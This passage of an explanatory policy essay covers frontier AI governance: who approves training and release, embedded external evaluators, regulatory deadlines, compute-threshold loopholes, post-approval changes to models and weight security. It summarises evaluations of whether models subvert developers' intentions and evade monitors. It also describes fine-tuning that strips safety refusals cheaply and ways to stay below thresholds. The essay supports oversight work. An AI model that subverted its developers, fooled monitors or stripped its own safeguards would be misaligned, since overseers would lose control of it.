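Anthropic has also used the same approval process for both decisions. Under the policy it followed until February 2026, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for further training or release. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the underlying reports with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors and trustees could therefore object beforehand, but the policy did not require them to vote on the model.

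Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and gave its members, who have no financial stake in the company, the right to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trust can influence who runs Anthropic, but replacing directors takes time. The developer of the example model could finish three weeks of pretraining before a new board met.

| Body | Power over training | Power over release |
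|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | None | Approves or refuses |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Recommends |
| OpenAI's leadership | Decides | Decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees and can require safeguards | Can halt |
| Anthropic's scaling officer and chief executive | Decide | Decide |
| Anthropic's board | Sees decisions and can replace the chief executive | Same |
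| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sees decisions and elects directors | Same |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an independent body an explicit veto over training. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining and OpenAI's two halts show that managers will sometimes stop work themselves. An outsider who disagreed with their decision to resume would have had no formal way to prevent it.

### Embedded evaluators

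Outside evaluators can make these internal decisions easier to check. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with the four organisations introduced earlier. The terms thezvi gives are much narrower than Altman's promise.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. A broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on the two agreeing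 on its scope. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. A longer study, planned for 2027, would cover how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Most of this work concerns training and internal use, where the board committee's stated powers are weakest. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments mainly as a way to check claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The new evaluators can also examine how training produced a model's behaviour.

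None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on a pre-approved list. This could deter someone who wanted to report a problem in confidence. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that the industry has no standard for such arrangements and that OpenAI expects to deepen its own over time.

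Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. They may have a grievance against the company, but they knew how it dealt with evaluators, and the published restrictions support their main complaint.

The publication terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post. Under the current terms, OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain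 how this limits its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Under the published terms, evaluators can advise but cannot stop a training run or a release. Their advice may also arrive late, since a developer could pretrain the example model more than five times during Apollo's four-month assessment. OpenAI could give the advice more weight by requiring evaluators' interim findings before each major decision and sending any serious disagreement to the foundation's committee.

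### The White House Accord

OpenAI says the evaluators fulfil commitments it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that day that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

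An auditor can check whether a company followed its own controls, including controls on training, but usually reports afterward. A board committee can act before a training run or a release if the company gives it the evidence and a veto. If the committee only receives reports, management still makes the decision. OpenAI already had a committee that could halt releases, so the accord may change more at companies without one.

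Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. Khan (2026) raises this problem in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* when discussing a similar audit requirement that OpenAI had proposed for federal law. She suggests rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer select them. She also points out that very few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer.

### A government evaluator that cannot refuse

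OpenAI set out that proposal in June 2026, in a blueprint for a federal framework. The proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, would carry out the evaluation once it had enough staff and equipment. It would test each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model.

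The blueprint also covers some activity before release. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess developers' security, internal use of highly capable models and progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would report their findings to the government, but again nobody would gain the power to stop the work.

Khan concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is close to advisory. A company that ignores a warning risks its reputation and may later face liability for severe harm. She thinks this is workable for most risks, but liability cannot undo a catastrophe. She also sees a legitimate reason to withhold the veto, since it would put a single government censor between a company and the public.

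The value of such advice depends on how often developers follow it. The worked example's limit on giving in to pressure also applies here, so with the 90% test, developers must heed at least 74% of CAISI's warnings for the project to be worthwhile. A company with a strong commercial reason to launch might ignore a warning, especially if the evidence was uncertain.

Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests. Amodei later wanted to extend this power to training. Both companies wanted the government to test models, but they disagreed about whether it should have the final decision.

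### When nobody rules in time

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, even if the agency was short of staff or hardware. Khan objects that the rule would bind developers least when the agency was busiest. For the worked example to break even, developers would have to follow 74% of warnings if every review finished on time, but about 82% of the remaining warnings if one review in ten ran out of time.

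A regulator with a veto would also need a rule for missed deadlines. Let m be the share of reviews that miss the deadline, and suppose the regulator's 90% test works normally in the other reviews.

| If the deadline passes | Expected value | Share of missed deadlines at which it reaches zero |
|---|---:|---:|
| The developer may release the model | 1.8 − 6.8m | 26% |
| The model stays unreleased | 1.8 − 2.8m | 64% |
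| The regulator gets 30 more days and finishes | 1.8 − 0.6m | Never |

The extension is best here because a month's delay does far less harm than releasing an untested model or shelving a safe one. It works only if the regulator finishes. Khan likewise suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic release.

American drug law has used both kinds of default. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an official reviewing thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which kept the 60 days from running out. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the agency's explicit approval before a drug could be sold. But a company can still begin the first trials in people 30 days after applying unless the agency stops it.

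An AI law could use different defaults for training and release. Automatic permission to train would be easier to justify if the developer had already passed a security inspection and the regulator could stop the run later. Automatic permission would be much harder to justify for publishing weights, because nobody could recall them.

Applicants can sometimes go to court. An American court can order an agency to stop delaying unreasonably, but it ordinarily cannot tell the agency what to decide. The case might also last longer than the few months in which a new model earns most of its money. A quick appeal to a separate panel would be more useful.

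A law would also have to specify whether anyone can appeal an approval. Outsiders could challenge an AI release, as the unions challenged the Lake Erie reactor's permit, but only if they knew about it. If the regulator approved training or internal use in secret, perhaps only employees or another agency could object.

### Supervising the company

An alternative to approving each model is to regulate the developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a law covering companies that, for example, spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. The paper cites finance and insurance, where regulators supervise companies because products change quickly.

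One argument against applying a compute threshold to each model is that it already misses important cases. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned before answering and improved with more time to think, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the bill that California's governor vetoed that month.

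Computation is also hard to count because developers restart failed runs from earlier checkpoints and use existing models to generate training data. Suppose a run takes 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer uses another 10^25 to generate the data. The model is above the 10^26 threshold only if the law counts both. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a law should cover a small new model if its design came from a larger, regulated model. A company-level rule would already apply to the small model's developer.

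A supervisor would see risks that are not tied to any particular model, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging a safety system. It could also follow one model through training, internal use and release without having to decide exactly where each stage ends.

American bank supervision shows how this might work. Examiners can inspect a bank's records without waiting for it to apply for anything. If they find unsafe practices, the regulator can hold a hearing and then order the bank to stop them, or order it to stop immediately in an emergency. The bank has ten days to ask a court to suspend an emergency order. Most of this work has no deadline, and the bank keeps operating unless the regulator intervenes.

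This last feature is a weakness for dangerous decisions that are hard to reverse. While a supervisor with doubts about a new model keeps asking for more information, the developer can train and use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between light and strict duties, so their proposal could also include fixed points at which a company needs permission. For example, the law could subject large developers to continuous inspection and still require approval before they publish the weights of their most capable models.

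A spending threshold would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. A law could cover such a company by keeping a model-based test as a second way to qualify. This would bring back some of the counting problems, but only for companies below the spending threshold.

### Independence, expertise and shared information

If separate bodies approved training and deployment, they would compete for many of the same experts, who are already scarce. Smith notes that people who understand machine learning mostly work in companies and universities. He suggests the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency as possible licensing authorities. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience protecting nuclear secrets, which could help it judge the security of a training run. The Commerce Department has more experience testing finished models.

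Khan expects a capable government evaluator to hire people from the companies it tests. She wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before officials can return to industry. Developers would also have to help design the tests because they have much of the expertise. The agency could still publish the methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say.

Some loss of expertise may be worth it for independence. In the worked example, suppose an independent reviewer catches 80% of dangerous models and never gives in to pressure to release them. An expert inside the company catches 90% but sometimes gives in. The expert does worse than the independent reviewer once the company releases more than about 12% of the models that fail the test.

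Splitting the decisions can also leave the second body without useful evidence from training. Suppose a warning sign appears during training in 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and a model that showed the sign later passes the usual release test. A reviewer who does not know about the warning would estimate a 2.7% chance that the model is dangerous, while one who knows would estimate 14.3%. On the worked example's figures, release is worthwhile only if the chance is below 11.1%, so the uninformed reviewer would approve the model and the informed one would refuse it.

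Losing this information lowers the project's value by 0.12 on average. Pressure to release lowers it more, by 0.068 for each percentage point of failed models that get through. A separate body that cut that share by two points would make up for the lost information. A regulator can avoid most of the information loss by giving the release body the full training record.

There is a good case for two panels within one agency, with different members but the same files and technical staff. Each panel could refuse approval, and neither could overrule the other. The release panel should also be able to question the developer's training team and outside evaluators directly, because officials who approved a troubled training run may be tempted not to pass on warnings they ignored.

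## Changes to a model after it has been approved

Even two panels with the same files would judge only one version of a model, tested under particular conditions. After approval, the developer, a customer or a stranger can change what the model does without another large training run. The table shows four ways to do this, with figures for the example model.

| Route | Extra computation | Who can do it | Approval it can make out of date |
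|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP for 100 million tokens | The developer, customers it allows, and anyone with the weights | Release |
| Distillation | About 5 × 10^23 FLOP for a smaller model | Anyone who can collect enough of the model's answers | Training and release |
| Better tools and software | No training | Anyone who can connect the model to other programs | Internal use and release |
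| More inference compute | 8 to 200 times as much for each answer | Anyone who can pay for it | Training and release |

### Fine-tuning

Companies fine-tune a model to teach it a specialist subject, a house style or a new skill. Suppose one of them adjusts all the example model's weights using 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels. The computation is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

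or one 200,000th of the pretraining run. At 30% utilisation this is about 50 chip-hours, which would cost $200 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier. The model is too big for one chip, so the company would need perhaps a hundred chips for half an hour.

Fine-tuning mostly improves abilities a model already has. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that it typically uses less than 1% as much computation as pretraining. They conclude that it seldom adds general abilities, though it can raise scores considerably in a narrow field such as mathematics. They mention one exception, a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining computation. For the example model, that would cost roughly $40,000 to $400,000, which many small companies could afford.

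Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards that justified a release. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for less than 20 cents. They also found that customers with innocent purposes could weaken a model's refusals by accident. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the price may be very different today. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a study of controls on running models, still rates output filters as inadequate against a moderately capable person who can fine-tune the model. That rating is based on published research, including the work by Qi and colleagues, not on new experiments with 2026 models.

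If reviewers approved a release because the model refuses to help with cyberattacks, that reason may not apply to a fine-tuned copy, which can have the same abilities without the refusals. The approval for training is less affected, because fine-tuning adds little to the total computation.

### When a modified model counts as new

European rules treat changes by a model's original developer differently from changes by outsiders. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) considers a model to be the same model from the start of its large pretraining run, however much the developer trains it later. The developer's own changes therefore never require it to start again with a new model. But it has to keep assessing and reducing serious risks for as long as the model is in use, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

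An outsider who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' numerical indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The example model took 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP including reinforcement learning, so a third is about 8.7 × 10^24. An outsider would have to fine-tune it on about 7 trillion tokens to reach that, at a cost of about $14 million. The 100-million-token job is 72,000 times too small. An outsider who cannot learn or estimate the original figure uses a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold instead, which is still far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

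The European Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. It says few modifications are this large today but expects more in future. But an outsider can remove a model's refusals for a tiny fraction of that amount, and this might significantly change the risk. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could in principle treat such an outsider as a developer. This looks unlikely in practice, since the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become responsible only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed one third. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word.

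Many customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers and never hold the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help determine who made the modification. If the developer is considered to have made it, its continuing duties also cover the fine-tuned version. That reading would be safer, since the developer can test that version and withdraw it.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower figure, 15% of the original compute, for deciding when fine-tuning should count towards a threshold. A model's loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they take 2% as the smallest improvement that can be detected reliably. Under a standard scaling formula, a 2% improvement takes 14.4% more training compute. For the example model, 15% is 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European figure. However, average loss is a poor measure of any one dangerous ability, and it doesn't measure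 whether the safeguards still work.

California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. This prevents a developer from avoiding the law by splitting one large run in two, but it does little about modifications that use few operations. The example model would need more than 600,000 fine-tuning jobs of 100 million tokens each to reach 10^26.

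Under the final version of the vetoed SB 1047, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would have created a new covered model. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, defined "post-training modification" much more broadly, to include giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. This definition better describes how models change, but a law requiring a review after every such modification would cover almost every business that builds on a model.

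### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a company uses the example model to generate 1 trillion tokens and trains a student with 20 billion parameters on them. Generating the text takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP and training the student takes 1.2 × 10^23. The total of 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP is 2% of the compute used to train the teacher, and would cost roughly $1 million.

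Students vary in how much of the teacher's ability they acquire. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability by up to a factor of ten. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In another set of experiments, the best students needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments they rely on were not designed to measure these savings. Most also involved models that are small by 2026 standards, so the factor of ten is a rough guide.

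The student would need no permit under a training rule set at 10^25 FLOP, and the officials who approved the teacher's release would never have tested the student. Under the EU's guidelines, developers checking a model against the threshold should count the computation used to generate private training data, including any text they discard, but they do not have to count the computation that trained the teacher. The student would therefore be at about one nineteenth of the threshold. If someone else had already published the trillion tokens, the company could also leave out the computation used to generate them.

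A developer could also train a powerful teacher, keep it inside the company and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model. The European guidelines may limit this tactic, because they treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product it sells. A regulator could argue that an unsold teacher fits that description, although the guidelines do not discuss the case.

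Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either cover any student model whose teacher model exceeds the threshold or make the threshold ten times lower for students, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The lower threshold would still miss the student in the example, and the rule based on the teacher would cover it only if the company disclosed where its training data came from.

### Tools and surrounding software

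A model can do more when other software lets it search for information, run programs, keep notes and check its own work. Building this software takes programmers' time but no training compute. Ansari argues that an agent's capability can come from the surrounding software as much as from the model.

Changes to the software around an approved model can improve its performance without changing its weights, and a rule based on training compute would not cover them. For example, if an agent has to complete 20 steps and gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish the whole task only 12% of the time. If the software detects every failed step and lets the agent try once more, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 82% of the time, using about 10% more inference. The gain would usually be smaller in practice, because real checks are less reliable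 and an agent may repeat its mistakes.

Reviewers test a model with particular tools, so giving it new ones makes its approvals for internal use and release out of date. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's strictest duties for frontier AI apply to "models", while systems and agents may be becoming more important sources of risk. A developer can seek approval for each set of permissions it gives a model, as suggested earlier for internal use, but it has less control over software that customers build on their own computers.

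### More inference compute

A model can also do better if it reasons for longer, or writes several answers and chooses the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the whole approach of regulating models by their training compute. Earlier research suggested that using ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as using three to ten times as much pretraining. Ord's rule of thumb falls within that range:

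effective pretraining = actual pretraining × (increase in inference)^0.7

The example model would perform like one pretrained with 10^26 FLOP if given eight times its usual inference, and like one pretrained with 10^27 FLOP if given 200 times. At 200 times, an answer that typically takes 1,000 tokens would take 200,000, or 8 × 10^16 FLOP. Generating it would take about two minutes on one chip at 30% utilisation and cost 13 cents. Even if chips were ten times less efficient at generating text, the answer would cost little more than a dollar. In Ord's own example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP when given 10,000 times as much inference.

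Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference brings no improvement, and that getting past it takes substantial research. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times its usual inference might waste most of it. But he saw companies raising the plateau quickly. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

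Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference can replace about 99% of the training compute before the gains plateau. The gains continue for longer in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times as much inference can make up for cutting training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. On these figures, the thousandfold gain in Ord's example is plausible for mathematics and coding but doubtful for most other work. The exception for coding is worrying because cyberattacks depend on it.

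Ord wrote when companies seemed to be gaining little from larger pretraining runs. That concern looks dated after the progress OpenAI described in November 2026, but the problem for thresholds remains because users can apply more inference compute to a model of any size.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count unusually heavy inference toward a model's training compute. Ord sees a serious problem with this, because one model could then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The law would regulate uses of a model instead of the model itself. He considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. A regulator could apply this before release, but Ord admits it would be more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also cover many more developers, now that reasoning models are common.

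A release reviewer can at least measure how much a model improves with more inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern also found in experiments, in which accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time inference compute grows by the same factor. If a model solved 30% of hacking tasks with the normal amount of compute, 40% with ten times as much and 50% with 100 times, a reviewer could expect about 60% with 1,000 times, unless accuracy levelled off first.

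### Building below the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos identify model expansion as a fourth way to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold, besides fine-tuning, reuse of existing models and extra inference. The developer adds untrained parameters to a smaller trained model and continues training. Experiments have found compute savings of 20% to 76%, though the highest figure comes from an image-recognition model.

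The largest saving they cite for a language model, about 60%, would reduce the example model's pretraining to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning would bring the total back above the threshold, to about 1.2 × 10^25. But the guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a developer could estimate 9.2 × 10^24 in good faith and not notify the Commission.

Even a developer that uses none of these techniques will eventually be able to build the same model below the threshold. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability on the most demanding tests falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model's pretraining a year later with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission can change its threshold, but each reduction would bring more developers under the rules.

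### Controls on a running model

Regulators could also set rules for what happens each time someone uses a model. Ansari examined 20 ways of doing this and found that commercial products already exist for 15 of them. These include counting the tokens a model uses for reasoning, identifying account holders, filtering outputs, limiting the number of requests, restricting an agent's tools and cutting off a customer's access.

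Ansari expects two more methods to be feasible in two or three years. One would use secure hardware to certify which model produced an answer, and the other would log which parts of a mixture-of-experts model each request uses. Two others need perhaps five to ten years of research: mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer, and hardware certificates for individual outputs. Ansari considers the last method, monitoring the energy used for each request, speculative.

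Commercial products may not do what a regulator needs. Companies count tokens mainly to bill customers, for example, and an account holder's name may be false. Ansari rated the methods from academic papers and the documentation of four large providers. A second person checked seven ratings, agreed with five, and differed by one grade on the other two. The ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to what exists but weaker evidence of how well it would work.

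Ansari judges none of the 20 methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also defeat safeguards inside the model, though separate controls on the developer's servers may still work. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate classifier blocks 95% of the rest, so that one in 200 succeeds. If a customer removes the refusals by fine-tuning, the classifier will still block most harmful requests, but one in 20 will succeed, ten times as many as before.

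A regulator can approve a specific file of weights, but it has no reliable proof that customers are using that file. Until secure hardware can certify which model produced each answer, the regulator has to trust the company or inspect the company's servers.

### Deciding when to review a model again

A developer can test each fine-tuned version before anyone uses it. An automatic test with 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000-token answers would take about 4 × 10^17 FLOP on the example model, 1/300 of the computation for the 100-million-token job. If the new version complied with 1% of such requests, the test would find about ten cases. It would detect a general weakening of the safeguards more easily than a new ability in a narrow field. A full expert review would be out of proportion to a $200 job, so the developer could reserve it for large jobs and sensitive subjects such as biology.

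Regulators could instead require a review when a model's measured abilities change by more than a set amount. The developer should compare each version with the last one that reviewers approved. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates of 3 points each could raise a test score by 30 points without setting off a 5-point trigger. The trigger also has to allow for chance. If two versions each attempt a different set of 400 tasks and solve about half, a gap of up to 7 points could easily be luck. A developer would need nearly 10,000 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point change, although fewer would do if both versions attempted the same tasks. A fall in refusals should also trigger a review, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards without adding abilities.

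Limits on customers can make some changes harder. A developer can decide who may fine-tune its model and on what data, but those restrictions may block a vaccine researcher along with someone planning an attack. Rate limits can slow distillation. A customer limited to 1 million output tokens a minute would need almost two years to collect the trillion tokens in the example. With 100 accounts, the customer would need only a week, so the limit works only if the developer can tell that one customer controls them all. A rate limit is much less useful against someone who wants to copy a single skill. If that took a billion tokens, one account could collect them in 17 hours.

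None of these measures applies when somebody else invents a better tool or reasoning technique. The weights stay the same, so the developer may have no reason to run a new test. Periodic renewal deals with this by making the approval expire unless reviewers extend it. Current laws require only continuing assessment or regular reports, such as SB 53's summaries on internal use, which are due quarterly or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses (Mayer Brown, 2025). A developer does not lose permission to use its model if the state is dissatisfied with a summary.

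If dangerous new techniques appear at random times, they go unexamined for half the renewal period on average. With annual renewal, the average delay is six months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Quarterly renewal cuts the delay to about six weeks. Each quarter, reviewers could concentrate on what the model can do with the best tools and reasoning techniques then available, without having to repeat every test. If they refused to renew, the developer could withdraw the model from its own servers but could not withdraw copies of published weights.

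Reviewers can also account for later changes when they first decide whether to approve a model. According to the California Legislature's summary, an early draft of SB 1047 would have required developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety and for possible modifications. Developers would have trouble judging this before the model exists, but at release testers can fine-tune the model, give it good software and let it reason for much longer than usual. If it is still safe enough, customers can make ordinary changes without a new review. However, reviewers will sometimes refuse a model that is safe as sold because a skilled customer could make it dangerous.

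## Copied, stolen and openly released weights

Refusing approval to deploy a model keeps it from the public only while everyone who holds a copy complies. Someone who stole the weights won't comply, and the refusal doesn't bind a developer elsewhere with an equally capable model. If the model's developer has already published the weights, refusing approval doesn't remove the copies people have downloaded.

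### Copying and running the example model

Developers often store weights at one byte per parameter, half the size assumed earlier. The example model's trillion weights then fill 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A link that carries 1 gigabit per second would transfer them in

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. At the prices and 30% utilisation assumed earlier, pretraining the model cost about $40 million. Whoever receives the file gets the benefit of that spending and needs far less hardware than the developer did. Eight B200 chips have enough memory to hold the weights, and renting them would cost $32 an hour.

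The developer can run the model on a much larger scale. Suppose pretraining took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Because generating text needs only the forward pass, the same hardware at the same efficiency could generate three tokens in the time it took to train on one:

3 × (2 × 10^13) ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 7 million tokens per second

At 50 tokens a second each, that is about 140,000 copies of the model working at once.

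This is a rough upper figure, because a model generates text one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. Long documents also take up memory and add computation that the formula leaves out. If the chips were a tenth as efficient as in training, the cluster would run about 14,000 copies, and a thief with eight chips could run about 27.

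Belfield points out that frontier training and large-scale inference depend on the same advanced chips, so a developer with permission to train a model also has the means to run it at scale. If a regulator approves training and later refuses release, the developer still has the model and a cluster that can run thousands of copies inside the company. To prevent this, the regulator would have to write a limit into the training permit, for example on how much of the cluster may run the new model before a review of internal use.

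### Why security has to be ready before training

A developer has something worth stealing as soon as it saves a capable checkpoint, long before anyone reviews a release. A stolen pretraining checkpoint may be especially dangerous because the developer has not yet trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centres used to train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold weights, private algorithms and training data in one place. Its expected attackers include capable states and sophisticated insiders.

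A model can still be stolen after reviewers refuse its release. If a shelved model stays on the company's servers and there is a 2% chance each month that someone steals it, the chance of theft within two years is about 38%. In the worked example, the project reaches its break-even point if a quarter of the dangerous models that reviewers refuse get out anyway and do their full damage, the same limit as for harm before release. At 2% a month, the chance of theft reaches a quarter after about 14 months. A decision to refuse release should therefore also specify what happens to the weights. The developer could delete them, or keep one copy offline if researchers still need it.

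Building strong security also takes much longer than training a model. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that protection against the most capable states could take five years of research and development. Pretraining the example model takes weeks or months. A developer that waited for a worrying test result before starting on security would finish years too late.

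### What RAND's security levels require

The five security levels mentioned earlier come from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND wanted developers and governments to have a shared language for discussing threats and protection. It defined each level by the attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
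| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and dishonest employees |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. A developer can't reach a security level by fixing one weakness, because an attacker needs only one that remains. RAND's early recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. For the highest level, it recommends isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

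Such a limit is much easier to apply to a training cluster than to one that serves customers. If only 1 megabit per second could leave the cluster, copying the example model would take about 93 days, which gives staff time to notice. But a cluster that sends customers 7 million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 28 megabytes a second, and at that rate the whole file could leave in ten hours. Releasing a model therefore tends to make its weights harder to protect, even when the developer keeps them private.

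SL5 had a definition but no detailed standard until May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a related project in which more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, are working out how to reach the level. Their work has to cover digital and physical security, employees and the supply chain. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national programme to speed this up.

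### What developers claim and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic's *Frontier model security* argued in 2023 that companies should protect frontier models far better than they protect other commercial technology. Anthropic took its most recent security steps in late 2026, alongside the six-week delay to pretraining.

Anthropic will train and run its most sensitive models on the restricted clusters it has set up. Mathur reports that the company also plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithms. This matters because a competitor that learns a cheaper way to train a model may not need to steal the weights. Anthropic is also replacing other companies' software with its own code, with help from Claude. That reduces its dependence on outside suppliers, but the new code will have its own flaws.

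The timing is sensible, since Anthropic is doing the work before the new model exists. The results are harder to judge, because neither Mathur nor Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* gives a RAND level for the clusters or mentions an outside test of them. Deutscher's (2026) *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* reports that OpenAI said on the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, but does not describe any new protection for OpenAI's weights.

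Outside estimates suggest some improvement over two years. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis that discusses events of 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. These are informed opinions rather than audits, and the 2025 speaker said companies do not publish their levels. If the latest estimate is right, a capable state could probably still steal a frontier model.

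The same analysis describes a breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. The group could use the model, but the analysis does not report that anyone copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the intrusion by revoking the contractor's access, which would not have stopped the group from using a stolen copy of the weights.

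Amodei wants auditors to stage simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their weights, according to Deutscher. A successful attack would be strong evidence of a weakness, but, as with sandbox tests, showing that the protection works would take many failed attacks. The testers would also have to be as capable as the real attackers, which for SL5 means the world's best intelligence agencies. Companies might need their own governments' help to arrange such a test.

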